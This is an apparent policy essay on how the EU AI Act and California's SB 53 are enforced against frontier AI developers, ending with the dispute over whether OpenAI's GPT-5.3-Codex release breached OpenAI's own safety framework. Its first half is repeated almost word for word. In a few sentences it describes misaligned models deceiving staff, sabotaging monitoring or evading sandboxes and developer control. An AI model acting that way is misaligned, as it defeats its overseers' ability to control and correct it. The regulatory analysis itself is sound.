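# The first enforcement of the EU AI Act and California's SB 53 against AI model developers

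## What the two laws require and who enforces them

The European Union's Artificial Intelligence Act (the AI Act) and California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) impose safety and transparency duties on the companies that develop the most capable AI models. A model is the trained software underneath a product such as a chatbot or a coding assistant. The AI Act also covers many other matters, from labels on deepfakes to bans on some uses of AI, but it has a separate chapter for "general-purpose AI models", which can do many different tasks and which other companies can build into their own products. SB 53 is much narrower, since it applies to a small number of developers and deals almost entirely with catastrophes.

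California could seek penalties from 1 January 2026. The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises providers of general-purpose models, received its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026. By early December 2026, neither law had led to a fine or a binding finding that a developer broke it. The threat of sanctions can therefore only be judged indirectly so far, from what the laws allow, how the two authorities have handled the first alleged lapses, and how other regulators behaved at the same stage.

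### What the AI Act asks of developers

*Article 53* of the Act, which the European Commission publishes online, gives every provider of a general-purpose model four basic duties. The provider must keep technical documentation on how it trained, tested and evaluated the model, and give it to the AI Office on request. It must give companies that build products on the model documents explaining the model's abilities and limits. It must have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, including a way to identify and respect rights holders' opt-outs. It must also publish a summary of the content it used for training. A developer that releases its model under a free licence and makes the weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) public is exempt from the two documentation duties, unless the model is among the most powerful.

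The provider is whoever puts the model on the EU market under its own name, wherever that company is based. As a rule of thumb, the European Commission's *General FAQ* treats a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 arithmetic operations and it can generate language, or images or video from text.

Heavier duties start at 10^25 operations, a hundred times higher. The Act presumes that a model above this threshold carries "systemic risk", meaning that its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models and could cause large-scale damage. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold or learning that it will. It can then argue that its model is less capable than expected for that amount of computation. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities warrant it, so a developer can't avoid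 the heavier duties simply by training more efficiently.

*Article 55*, reproduced on the site artificialintelligenceact.eu, lists the extra duties for providers of models with systemic risk. They must evaluate their models, including by adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make the model misbehave. They must also assess and reduce systemic risks at EU level, report serious incidents to the AI Office "without undue delay", and protect both the model and the hardware it runs on against attack. The article contains hardly any numbers, so a provider can't tell from the Act alone how many days count as undue delay or how much cybersecurity is adequate.

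The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice supplies the details that the Act leaves out. Independent experts drafted it, and the Commission published it on 10 July 2025. Its transparency and copyright chapters are for all providers, while its safety and security chapter is for providers of models with systemic risk. Signing is voluntary. Providers that follow the Code can use it to demonstrate compliance, and those that don't must show that they comply by other adequate means. *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (European Commission, 2025) lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta is not on the list.

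Signing the Code gives a provider a way to prove that it complies with the Act. A signatory that ignores one of its commitments loses its most convenient proof, but the Commission can fine it only for infringing the Act, and would still have to show which legal duty it broke. When the Commission sets the amount of a fine, it must under the Act take commitments under the Code into account. Signing may also affect how much scrutiny a provider gets. In *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (2026), Joel Christoph, a fellow at Harvard Kennedy School, points out that the Commission's guidelines promise signatories more trust and warn other providers, of which Meta is his obvious example, to expect more requests for information.

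The Act's duties have applied since 2 August 2025 to models placed on the market on or after that day, but the Commission's powers to investigate and fine began only on 2 August 2026. For the first year, the Commission said it would treat signatories that had not yet implemented everything as acting in good faith. Models already on the market before August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. The AI Office therefore cannot act on an older model before then, even if it can already act on a newer model that the same company offers in the same app. Some press coverage of a "delayed" AI Act refers to the Digital Omnibus, a 2026 law that postponed the rules for "high-risk" AI systems, such as those used in hiring. The postponement did not change the August 2026 powers over general-purpose models, as the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026) notes.

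### What the AI Office can do

The European Commission's mildest formal power is to request information. Under Article 91 of the EU AI Act, it can demand the documentation a provider must already keep and any other information needed to assess compliance. The request must state its legal basis, its purpose, a deadline, and the fines for a wrong or misleading answer. The Commission can make a request without finding that the provider did anything wrong.

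If documents are not enough, the AI Office can evaluate the model. It can also do so to investigate a systemic risk, in particular after an alert from its scientific panel, a group of 60 independent experts. Under the European Commission's *Article 92*, it can ask for access through the model's programming interface or by other technical means, "including source code", and bring in outside experts. The Commission's implementing rules, adopted in July 2026, are more intrusive than the Act's wording suggests. Under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), access can extend to the model's weights and the infrastructure that hosts it, and can match or exceed what the provider's own employees have. The Commission can also make the provider switch off logging so that the company can't watch what the evaluators are doing. The unit in charge of evaluations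 had 36 staff when the powers began, according to Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*.

The Commission can then ask a provider to come into compliance, or to reduce a systemic risk if an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern". The most severe requests are to restrict the model's availability, withdraw it from the market or recall it. The European Commission's *Article 93* calls these measures requests, but refusing one is grounds for a fine. A provider can instead offer commitments to reduce a systemic risk, which the Commission can make binding and then close the matter.

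Finally, the Commission may fine a provider that "intentionally or negligently" infringed the Act up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission must first send its preliminary findings to the provider, which then has at least 21 days to respond in writing. The Court of Justice of the European Union can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

The European Commission's *Article 101*, in the version consolidated on 27 July 2026, sets the same maximum fine, 3% of turnover or €15 million, on four grounds: infringing the Act, failing to answer a request properly, failing to carry out a measure, and denying access to a model. Secondary accounts disagree about the fine for ignoring a request. Christoph gives a lower ceiling of 1% of turnover or €7.5 million for failing to answer a request for information or refusing access for an evaluation, but the law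 has no such tier.

Under the AI Act, a provider that refuses the AI Office's request for information can be fined as much as for the breach the information would reveal, and it may be fined for both. If the ceiling were 1% for refusing and 3% for the breach, a provider holding proof of a serious breach might do better to withhold it and pay the smaller fine. Requests for information would then be a weak tool, and everything else the AI Office does depends on them.

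The AI Office does not have to use its powers in the escalating order Christoph describes, though it probably will in most cases. In an urgent case, the Commission can order interim measures before it opens proceedings for a fine, based on a prima facie finding of infringement. Those measures can include keeping a model off the market, so the most drastic step may come first if a model looks dangerous enough.

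In *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers*, an answer on its help pages, the European Commission calls informal "technical compliance dialogues" with developers its first tool of choice. It adds that "in one important way, nothing changes in August", and that it may use its formal powers where the dialogues fall short.

The Commission has five years to fine a provider, counted from the date of the breach or, if the breach is continuing, from the date it stops. Each request for information, and even each invitation to a formal "structured dialogue", restarts the five years, up to a normal maximum of ten. A breach in the autumn of 2026 can therefore lead to a fine in 2031, even if the Commission takes no action for years before it sends the provider its preliminary findings.

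### What SB 53 asks of developers

California's law has higher thresholds. *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), AGORA's archived copy of the law, defines a frontier model as one that took more than 10^26 operations to train, including later fine-tuning. This is ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk. Anyone who has trained such a model, or started to, is a "frontier developer". A "large frontier developer" also had, together with its affiliates, more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year. Most of the duties and all of the penalties apply only to large frontier developers.

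The Commission can add a model that falls below the threshold, but no California agency can. The state's Department of Technology must recommend updates to the definitions every year, starting by 1 January 2027, but only the Legislature can adopt them. If developers learn to build equally dangerous models with less computing power, SB 53 will not cover those models until the Legislature updates the definitions.

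A large developer's central duty is to write, implement, comply with and publish a safety framework, which the statute calls a "frontier AI framework". The framework describes how the developer decides whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk, what it does to reduce that risk, how it uses outside assessors, how it protects unreleased weights from theft, and how it handles the dangers of using its models inside the company. The developer must review the framework every year. If it makes a material change, it must publish the new version with a justification within 30 days.

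SB 53 defines "catastrophic risk" by both the scale of the harm and how it comes about. A single incident must be able to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion of damage to property. It must also come about in one of three ways: the model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; it carries out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight; or it evades the control of its developer or user. The widely read summary in the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* wrongly lists the casualty threshold and these three ways as if any one of them were enough.

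SB 53 leaves the substance of the framework to the developer. According to an analysis for the California State Assembly, the bill "does not prescribe any particular standards" for the disclosures and only requires developers to explain whether and how they manage catastrophic risk. The state can then enforce the commitments a developer makes. A company that commits to a specific test before every release can face a penalty for skipping it once, while the state has little to enforce against a competitor that states only vague intentions. This gives developers a reason to keep their commitments vague, which the law only partly offsets. A large developer must address every topic on the statutory list. It also must not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or about how well it follows its own framework, although it has a defence if the statement was reasonable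 and made in good faith.

Every frontier developer must also publish a transparency report before or when it releases a new frontier model. A smaller developer's report covers basic information, such as the release date, intended uses and restrictions on use. A large developer must add summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments, their results, and how far outside evaluators took part. It must also send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risks from internal use, every three months unless it sets another reasonable schedule.

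SB 53 requires frontier developers of any size to report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it. The law limits the term to four kinds of event. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

Finally, the law protects some whistleblowers. A developer may not silence employees whose job involves assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents, or punish them for reporting a concern, if they have reasonable cause to believe that the company has broken the law or poses a specific and substantial danger through a catastrophic risk. These employees can report directly to the attorney general. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it. Employees in other roles have to rely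 on California's general whistleblower law.

### Who enforces SB 53

California splits the work between two bodies. The Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) receives the information but cannot punish anyone. It runs a reporting portal, which it describes in *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*. Developers use the portal to file incident reports and summaries of their internal risks, and members of the public can also report incidents there. Cal OES must review the incident reports that developers send and may pass them on to the Legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies. From January 2027, it must also produce an annual report with anonymised totals.

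SB 53 does not give the office power to demand a document, test a model, order a developer to change something or impose a fine. The office also doesn't have to forward a troubling report to anyone. The reports are exempt from California's public records law, so the public won't see them. CalMatters (2025) raised this limit on transparency in its account of the law's critics.

Only the attorney general can seek a penalty under SB 53, and only by suing. A large developer is liable if it fails to publish or submit a required document, makes a prohibited false statement, fails to report an incident, or doesn't comply with its own framework. A court can impose up to $1 million per violation, depending on its severity. Smaller frontier developers also have duties under SB 53, but this penalty does not apply to them. The statute gives the attorney general no special right to inspect a model, so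 to investigate, the office must rely on whatever powers it has under other California law, on what developers publish and report, and on information from insiders.

The AI Office has more ways to get information. Besides its formal powers, it has a secure channel for whistleblowers and another for companies that build on general-purpose models and want to report the provider. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) announced both channels in August. The Office can investigate the tips it receives and impose the fine itself, without going to court first.

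### How large the penalties are

For a hypothetical developer with $20 billion in annual turnover, the maximum fine under the AI Act would be $600 million, or 3% of turnover. The Act's alternative ceiling of €15 million exceeds 3% only for companies with turnover below €500 million, so it would not apply. Under SB 53, the maximum would be $1 million for each violation, or 0.005% of turnover.

Multiple violations could narrow the gap, but closing it would take 600, each penalized at the maximum. SB 53 doesn't explain how to count violations. If a company skips a promised safety test and then releases a model to millions of people, a court will have to decide whether that is one violation or one for each day the model stays available. That decision matters more to the law's force than almost anything else in the text. The low ceiling was a political choice. According to the Future of Privacy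 Forum, SB 1047, the predecessor bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed, would have capped penalties at 10% of the cost of a model's computing power for a first violation and 30% for later ones. For a model that took $1 billion of computing to train, the penalty for a first violation could have reached $100 million.

The EU's power to take a model off the market may be a bigger threat than the fine. If our hypothetical company earned a quarter of its turnover in the EU, all of it from one model, a little over six weeks off the market would cost it $600 million in sales. SB 53 gives California no comparable power.

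### What makes a threat credible

A maximum penalty tells you what could happen to a company in the worst case. When a company decides how much to spend on compliance, it cares about what it expects to happen. The usual way to write this down is as an expected sanction:

**E = p × q × S ÷ (1 + r)^t**

Here p is the chance that the regulator detects a breach, q is the chance of a sanction after detection, and S is the size of the sanction. The last part discounts for delay, where t is the number of years until the company has to pay and r is the annual rate at which it discounts future costs. *Credibility* is the degree to which firms expect a breach to lead to a sanction that costs more than compliance would have. A threat is credible if firms believe that E is larger than what they save by breaking the rule.

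Suppose, using invented numbers, that our $20 billion company can save $10 million by skipping a safety evaluation. It estimates a 50% chance that the regulator finds out and, if so, a 20% chance of a sanction. It expects any fine to come three years later and discounts it at 10% a year. If it expects the full European fine of $600 million, E is about $45 million, and the company should do the evaluation. But regulators rarely start at the maximum. If the company expects a tenth of that fine under the same law, E falls to about $4.5 million, and skipping the evaluation saves money on average.

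For a single violation of SB 53, the same assumptions give an E of about $75,000. Even if detection and punishment were certain and immediate, the company would pay a $1 million penalty to save $10 million. So SB 53 will deter large developers only if courts count many violations in one course of conduct, or if the companies fear something other than the penalty, such as embarrassment, legal fees, internal emails coming out in a lawsuit, or worried customers. I would not dismiss these concerns, but the formula leaves them out, and they are hard to measure.

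## What the two laws require and who enforces them

The European Union's Artificial Intelligence Act (the AI Act) and California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) put safety and transparency duties on the companies that develop the most capable AI models. A model is the trained software underneath a product such as a chatbot or a coding assistant. The AI Act also covers many other matters, including labels on deepfakes and bans on some uses of AI, but it has a separate chapter for "general-purpose AI models", which can do many different tasks and which other companies can build into their own products. SB 53 is much narrower, since it applies to a small number of developers and deals almost entirely with catastrophic risks.

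California could seek penalties under SB 53 from 1 January 2026. The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises providers of general-purpose models, received its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026. By early December 2026, neither law had led to a fine or a binding finding that a developer had broken it. For now, the threat of sanctions can be judged only indirectly, from what the laws allow, how the two authorities have handled the first alleged lapses, and how other regulators behaved at the same stage.

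### What the AI Act asks of developers

*Article 53*, a page in the European Commission's online edition of the Act, sets out four basic duties for every provider of a general-purpose model. The provider must keep technical documentation on how it trained, tested and evaluated the model, and give it to the AI Office on request. It must give companies that build products on the model enough documentation to understand the model's abilities and limits. It must have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, including a way to identify and respect rights holders' opt-outs. It must also publish a summary of the content it used for training. The two documentation duties do not apply to a developer that releases its model under a free licence and makes the weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) available to all, unless the model is among the most powerful.

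The provider is the company that puts the model on the EU market under its own name, wherever that company is based. As a rule of thumb, the European Commission's *General FAQ* treats a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 arithmetic operations and it can generate either language or images or video from text.

Heavier duties start at 10^25 operations, a hundred times higher. Above that threshold, the Act presumes that a model carries "systemic risk", meaning its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models and could do damage on a large scale. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that it will. It can argue at that point that its model is less capable than expected for that amount of computation. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as carrying systemic risk if its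 capabilities warrant it, so a developer can't avoid the heavier duties simply by training more efficiently.

Article 55 sets out the extra duties for providers of models with systemic risk (text reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55*). They must evaluate their models, including by adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make the model misbehave. They must also assess and reduce systemic risks at EU level, report serious incidents to the AI Office "without undue delay", and protect both the model and its physical infrastructure against attack. These duties contain hardly any numbers, and the Act itself does not specify how many days count as undue delay or how much cybersecurity is adequate.

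The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice supplies details that the Act leaves open. Independent experts drafted it, and the Commission published it on 10 July 2025. It has chapters on transparency and copyright for all providers, and one on safety and security for providers of models with systemic risk. Signing is voluntary. Providers can demonstrate compliance by following the Code, and those that don't must use other adequate means. The signatory list in the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) includes Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI, but not Meta. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter.

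The Commission can fine a provider for infringing the Act, and the Code is only a means of proving compliance with it. A signatory that ignores one of its commitments loses its most convenient proof, but the Commission must still show which legal duty it broke. The Act requires the Commission to take commitments under the Code into account when it sets the amount of a fine. Signing may also affect how much scrutiny a provider gets. Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, points out that the Commission's guidelines, in which it promises signatories more trust, also warn other providers, of which Meta is the obvious example, to expect more requests for information.

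The duties have applied since 2 August 2025 to models that came onto the market on or after that day, but the Commission's powers to investigate and fine began only on 2 August 2026. The Commission said that, during the first year, it would treat signatories that had not yet implemented everything as acting in good faith. Models already on the market before August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. A 2026 amendment, the Digital Omnibus, delayed the Act's main rules for "high-risk" AI systems, but as the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026) notes, it did not change the August 2026 powers over general-purpose models. Until August 2027, a model's release date therefore determines whether the AI Office can hold its provider to these duties, so the office may be able to enforce them for one of a company's models but not for another in the same app.

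### What the AI Office can do

The European Commission's mildest formal power is to request information. Under Article 91 of the AI Act, it can demand the documentation that a provider must already keep, plus anything else it needs to assess compliance. The request must state its legal basis, its purpose, a deadline, and the fines for a wrong or misleading answer. The Commission can send one without finding that the provider did anything wrong.

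If documents are not enough, the AI Office can evaluate the model itself. It can also do so to investigate a systemic risk, in particular after an alert from its scientific panel, a group of 60 independent experts. The European Commission's *Article 92* allows it to request access through the model's programming interface or by other technical means, "including source code", and to bring in outside experts. The implementing rules that the Commission adopted in July 2026 are more intrusive than the Act's wording suggests. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lets access extend to the model's weights, the infrastructure that hosts it, and everything the provider's own employees can reach. The Commission can also make the provider switch off logging, so that the company can't watch the evaluators' work. The evaluation unit that would use this access had 36 staff when the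 powers began, according to Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*.

The Commission can then request corrective measures, asking a provider to comply with the Act or to reduce a systemic risk if an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern". The strongest measures it can request are restricting the model's availability, withdrawing it from the market or recalling it. The European Commission's *Article 93* uses the verb "request", but refusing is itself a ground for a fine. A provider can instead offer commitments to reduce a systemic risk, and the Commission can make those binding and close the matter.

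The Commission may fine a provider that "intentionally or negligently" infringed the Act up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It must first send the provider its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a written response. The Court of Justice of the European Union can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

The European Commission's *Article 101*, in the version consolidated on 27 July 2026, sets the same maximum fine, 3% of turnover or €15 million, for four grounds: infringing the Act, failing to answer a request for information properly, failing to carry out a measure, and denying access to a model. Secondary accounts disagree about the fine for ignoring a request. Christoph gives a lower maximum of 1% of turnover or €7.5 million for providers that fail to answer a request or refuse access for an evaluation, but the law has no such tier.

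The difference matters when a provider holds a document proving a serious breach and the AI Office asks for it. If the ceiling were 1% for withholding the document and 3% for the breach, the provider might do better to withhold it and pay the smaller fine. Under the actual text, withholding it can bring as large a fine as the breach itself. Otherwise, requests for information would be a weak tool, and most of what the AI Office does later depends on them.

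Christoph describes the powers as an escalating sequence. Most cases will probably go that way, but the rules do not require it. In an urgent case, the Commission can order interim measures on a prima facie finding of infringement, before it opens proceedings for a fine. It may therefore start with the most drastic step, keeping a model off the market, if the model looks dangerous enough.

The AI Office can also hold informal "technical compliance dialogues" with developers, a step below all of these. *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers*, a European Commission question-and-answer page, describes the dialogues as the office's first tool of choice. It adds that "in one important way, nothing changes in August", and that the office may turn to its formal powers where the dialogues fall short.

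The Commission has five years to impose a fine, counted from the date of the breach or, if the breach is continuing, from the date it stops. Each request for information or invitation to a structured dialogue restarts the five years, up to a normal maximum of ten years. A provider that broke the rules in autumn 2026 could hear nothing for years and still receive a fine in 2031.

### What SB 53 asks of developers

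California's SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a frontier model as one that took more than 10^26 operations to train, including later fine-tuning. This is ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk. Anyone who has trained such a model, or started to, is a "frontier developer". A "large frontier developer" is one that, together with its affiliates, also had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year. Most of the duties and all of the civil penalties apply to large frontier developers.

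The Commission can bring a model that falls below the threshold under its law, but no California agency can. The state's Department of Technology must recommend updates to the definitions every year, starting by 1 January 2027, but only the Legislature can adopt them. If developers learn to build equally dangerous models with less computing power, SB 53 will not cover those models until the Legislature acts.

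SB 53's central requirement is that large developers write, implement, comply with and publish a safety framework, called a "frontier AI framework" in the statute. The framework must describe how the developer decides whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk, what it does to reduce that risk, how it uses outside assessors, how it protects unreleased model weights from theft, and how it manages the risks of using its models internally. The developer must review the framework every year and publish the new version, with a justification, within 30 days of any material change.

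Under SB 53, a risk is "catastrophic" only if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also involve the model doing one of three things: giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight; or evading the control of its developer or user. The summary in the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* lists the casualty threshold and these three acts as if any one were sufficient, but the statute requires both harm on that scale and one of the acts.

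SB 53 leaves the substance of the framework to the developer. An analysis for the California State Assembly observed that the bill "does not prescribe any particular standards" for the disclosures and only makes developers explain whether and how they manage catastrophic risk. The state enforces the commitments a developer makes, so a company that commits to a specific test before every release can face a penalty for skipping it once, while a competitor that states only vague intentions leaves the state very little to enforce. This gives developers a reason to keep their commitments vague, which the law only partly offsets. A large developer must address every topic on the statutory list, and it must not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or about how well it follows its own framework, although it has a defence if the statement was reasonable and made in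 good faith.

Every frontier developer must also publish a transparency report before or when it releases a new frontier model. A smaller developer's report covers basic information, such as the release date, intended uses and restrictions on use. A large developer must add summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments, their results, and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. It must also send the state a summary of any assessment of risks from internal use, every three months unless it sets another reasonable schedule.

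SB 53 requires frontier developers of any size to report a "critical safety incident", which it limits to four kinds of event, within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

Finally, the law protects some whistleblowers. A developer may not punish or silence an employee whose job involves assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents, if that employee has reasonable cause to believe that the company has broken the law or poses a specific and substantial danger through a catastrophic risk. These employees can report directly to the attorney general. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it. Employees in other roles who discover a problem have to rely on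 California's general whistleblower law.

### Who enforces SB 53

California splits the work between two bodies. The Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES), which also prepares the state for disasters such as wildfires and earthquakes, receives the incident reports but cannot punish anyone. It runs a confidential portal where, according to Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*, developers file incident reports and their summaries of internal risks. Members of the public can also report incidents there. The office must review developers' incident reports and may share them with the Legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies. From January 2027, it must also produce an annual report with anonymised totals.

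SB 53 does not authorize the office to demand a document, test a model, order a developer to change something or impose a fine. It also does not require the office to forward a troubling report to anyone. The public won't see the reports because they are exempt from California's public records law. CalMatters (2025) counted this exemption among the law's limits.

Only the attorney general can seek a penalty under SB 53, and only by suing. A large developer is liable if it fails to publish or submit a required document, makes a prohibited false statement, fails to report an incident, or doesn't comply with its own framework. A court can impose a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity. Smaller frontier developers also have duties under SB 53, but they aren't subject to this penalty. The statute gives the attorney general no special right to inspect a model, so any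 investigation must rely on powers under other California law, what developers publish and report, and insiders.

The AI Office has more ways to get information. Besides its formal powers, it has a secure channel for whistleblowers and another for companies that build on general-purpose models and want to report the provider (European Commission, *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*, 2026). The Commission can investigate a tip and impose a fine itself, without going to court first.

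### How large the penalties are

Under the AI Act, a hypothetical developer with $20 billion in annual turnover could be fined up to 3% of that, or $600 million. The Act's alternative ceiling of €15 million matters only for companies with less than €500 million in turnover, where it is more than 3%. SB 53 would limit the same developer's fine to $1 million per violation, or 0.005% of its turnover.

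Multiple violations could narrow the gap, but closing it would take 600, each penalized at the maximum. SB 53 doesn't specify how to count violations. If a company skips a promised safety test and then releases a model to millions of people, that could be one violation or one for each day the model stays available. A court may have to decide, and the law's force depends heavily on the answer. The low maximum penalty was a political choice. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, SB 1047, the predecessor bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed, would have allowed penalties of up to 10% of the cost of a model's computing power for a first violation and up to 30% for later ones. For a model that took $1 billion of computing to train, the penalty for a first violation could have reached $100 million.

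The EU's power to take a model off the market may be a stronger sanction than the fine. If the hypothetical company earned a quarter of its turnover in the EU, and all of that depended on one model, a little over six weeks off the market would cost it $600 million in sales. SB 53 contains no comparable power.

### What makes a threat credible

A maximum penalty is the worst case. When a company decides how much to spend on compliance, it cares about what it expects to happen, and the standard way to write this down is as an expected sanction:

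E = p × q × S ÷ (1 + r)^t

Here p is the chance that the regulator detects a breach, q is the chance of a sanction once it has, and S is the size of that sanction. The number of years until the company has to pay is t, and r is the annual rate at which it discounts future costs. *Credibility* is the degree to which firms believe that E is larger than what they save by breaking the rule.

As a hypothetical example, suppose the $20 billion company can save $10 million by skipping a safety evaluation. It thinks there is a 50% chance that the regulator finds out and, if so, a 20% chance of a sanction. It expects any fine to come three years later and discounts it at 10% a year. If it expects the full European fine of $600 million, E is about $45 million and the company should do the evaluation. If it guesses that the regulator would impose only a tenth of that under the same law, E falls to about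 $4.5 million and skipping the evaluation saves money.

For a single violation of SB 53, the same assumptions give an E of about $75,000. Even if detection and punishment were certain and immediate, the company would pay $1 million to save $10 million. So if SB 53 does deter large developers from breaches like this one, they either expect courts to count many violations in one course of conduct or fear something other than the penalty, such as embarrassment, legal fees, or internal emails coming out in a lawsuit. These may well harm a developer more than the fine would, but they are hard to measure, and the formula omits them.

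*Forbearance* is a regulator's choice not to sanction a breach that it could sanction. The AI Office's patience before August 2026 doesn't qualify, since it had no power to fine anybody, but its dialogues since then might, if they turn up breaches. Forbearance is often sensible. A quick fix may protect the public better than years of litigation, and an honest company can easily misjudge what duties as loosely worded as those in Article 55 require. But other companies see only that there was no sanction, and lower their estimate of q. A sanction raises that estimate, and this effect on firms other than the one sanctioned is called *general deterrence*.

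A regulator's first responses are therefore unusually informative. Before an authority has decided any cases, companies are guessing at p, q, S and t, and a single response can change all four estimates, whereas a fifty-first decision would hardly change them. An early response can also settle questions that the text leaves open, such as how to count violations or whether a promise to do better is enough to end a case. Christoph makes a version of this argument about the AI Office, whose early choices he expects to affect how seriously developers take the Code of Practice. He reasons mainly by analogy with an earlier EU law on online platforms, so the effect is plausible but has not been measured. Silence is harder to interpret than action, because a regulator that has fined nobody after four months may be timid or may be halfway through a careful investigation, and outsiders can't easily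 tell which. Smaller early moves, such as a request for information or the opening of proceedings, therefore deserve attention well before any fine.

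## The complaints that OpenAI broke its own safety framework

The first public allegation under SB 53 came less than six weeks after the law took effect. In early February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model that writes software and can work through long programming tasks alone. Within days the Midas Project, a nonprofit watchdog, accused OpenAI of leaving out safeguards that the company's own safety framework required. OpenAI denied it (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*). In September the Midas Project made a second accusation, about three later releases. Both disputes are about what OpenAI had promised in a framework it wrote itself.

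### The wording in dispute

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sorts dangerous abilities into two levels, "High" and the more serious "Critical". A model is High for cybersecurity if it removes existing bottlenecks to large-scale hacking, for example by carrying out whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model OpenAI treated as High in this category. OpenAI wrote in the *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), the safety report released with the model, that it couldn't be certain the model was this capable. But it couldn't rule this out, because the model had passed the thresholds on all three of OpenAI's hacking tests.

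A table in the framework lists the safeguards that a High rating triggers. For cybersecurity, the safeguards column includes protection against misalignment "for large-scale internal deployment". A misaligned model pursues aims its developer did not intend, perhaps by deceiving staff or sabotaging the systems that monitor it. The column does not make this requirement depend on how autonomous the model is.

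OpenAI relies on a condition one column to the left, in the description of the risk. There it wrote that "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, a model able to get around sandboxes and monitoring could compromise the company's ability to manage every other risk. Long-range autonomy means being able to carry out a long series of actions, such as an entire cyberattack, without human direction. OpenAI reads the two columns together to mean that the misalignment safeguards address a danger that arises only when a model has both abilities, so a model without long-range autonomy doesn't need them.

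That is a reasonable way to read the table, because the entries in the safeguards column are labeled "risk-specific" and OpenAI says it chooses safeguards by starting from the plausible ways a risk could come about.

However, an appendix to the same document fits this reading poorly. It lists the arguments OpenAI can use to show that its misalignment safeguards are good enough for a High model, and one of them is that the model lacks the autonomy to cause severe harm by itself. If a lack of autonomy removed the requirement, there would be little reason to list it as a way of meeting the requirement. Another table, on long-range autonomy, calls for a "misalignment" safeguards report if a model is High or Critical in any tracked category. This is weaker evidence, because the table's heading calls its entries "potential" responses, and the row may cover only models that already have long-range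 autonomy. Even so, the text better supports the critics. The High rating creates the requirement, and proving that the model lacks autonomy is one way to meet it. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the 2025 version, also describes cybersecurity as the only category that triggers safeguards against misalignment.

OpenAI conceded in the system card that it had "recently realized" the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and could give the impression that any High cyber model in internal use needed the safeguards. It said it had intended the narrower meaning and would make that explicit in future versions. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, replied that the text did not look ambiguous to him and that OpenAI could have updated it before the release.

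SB 53 gives developers 30 days to publish material changes to their frameworks. OpenAI had nothing more to publish if the note only explained what the framework had always meant. But if the note narrowed the requirement, OpenAI needed to publish an amended framework, and a note in one model's system card was probably not enough.

The disputed safeguards are for large-scale use inside OpenAI, so releasing the model to the public didn't trigger them. The attorney general would have to show how widely OpenAI's own staff were using the model. The system card gives some indication of this, as it describes a large-scale monitoring system that covered all internal Codex use through OpenAI's standard tools.

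### Whether the model lacked autonomy

Even if the critics' reading is right, OpenAI can argue that it met the requirement by showing that GPT-5.3-Codex wasn't autonomous enough to be dangerous. A spokesperson told Nolan that the model had not demonstrated long-range autonomy on "proxy evaluations", and that internal experts, including the company's Safety Advisory Group, had confirmed this.

OpenAI acknowledged in the system card that it had no robust tests for long-range autonomy and had relied on substitutes such as TerminalBench, a set of computer tasks. The Midas Project pointed out that an earlier and weaker OpenAI model already led global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. The system card also reports that testers at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation saw GPT-5.3-Codex produce new findings after tens of hours of analysis. None of this proves that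 the model could have carried out an undirected cyberattack, which is roughly what the framework means by autonomy, but it does make the opposite conclusion look less secure than the word "confirmed" implies.

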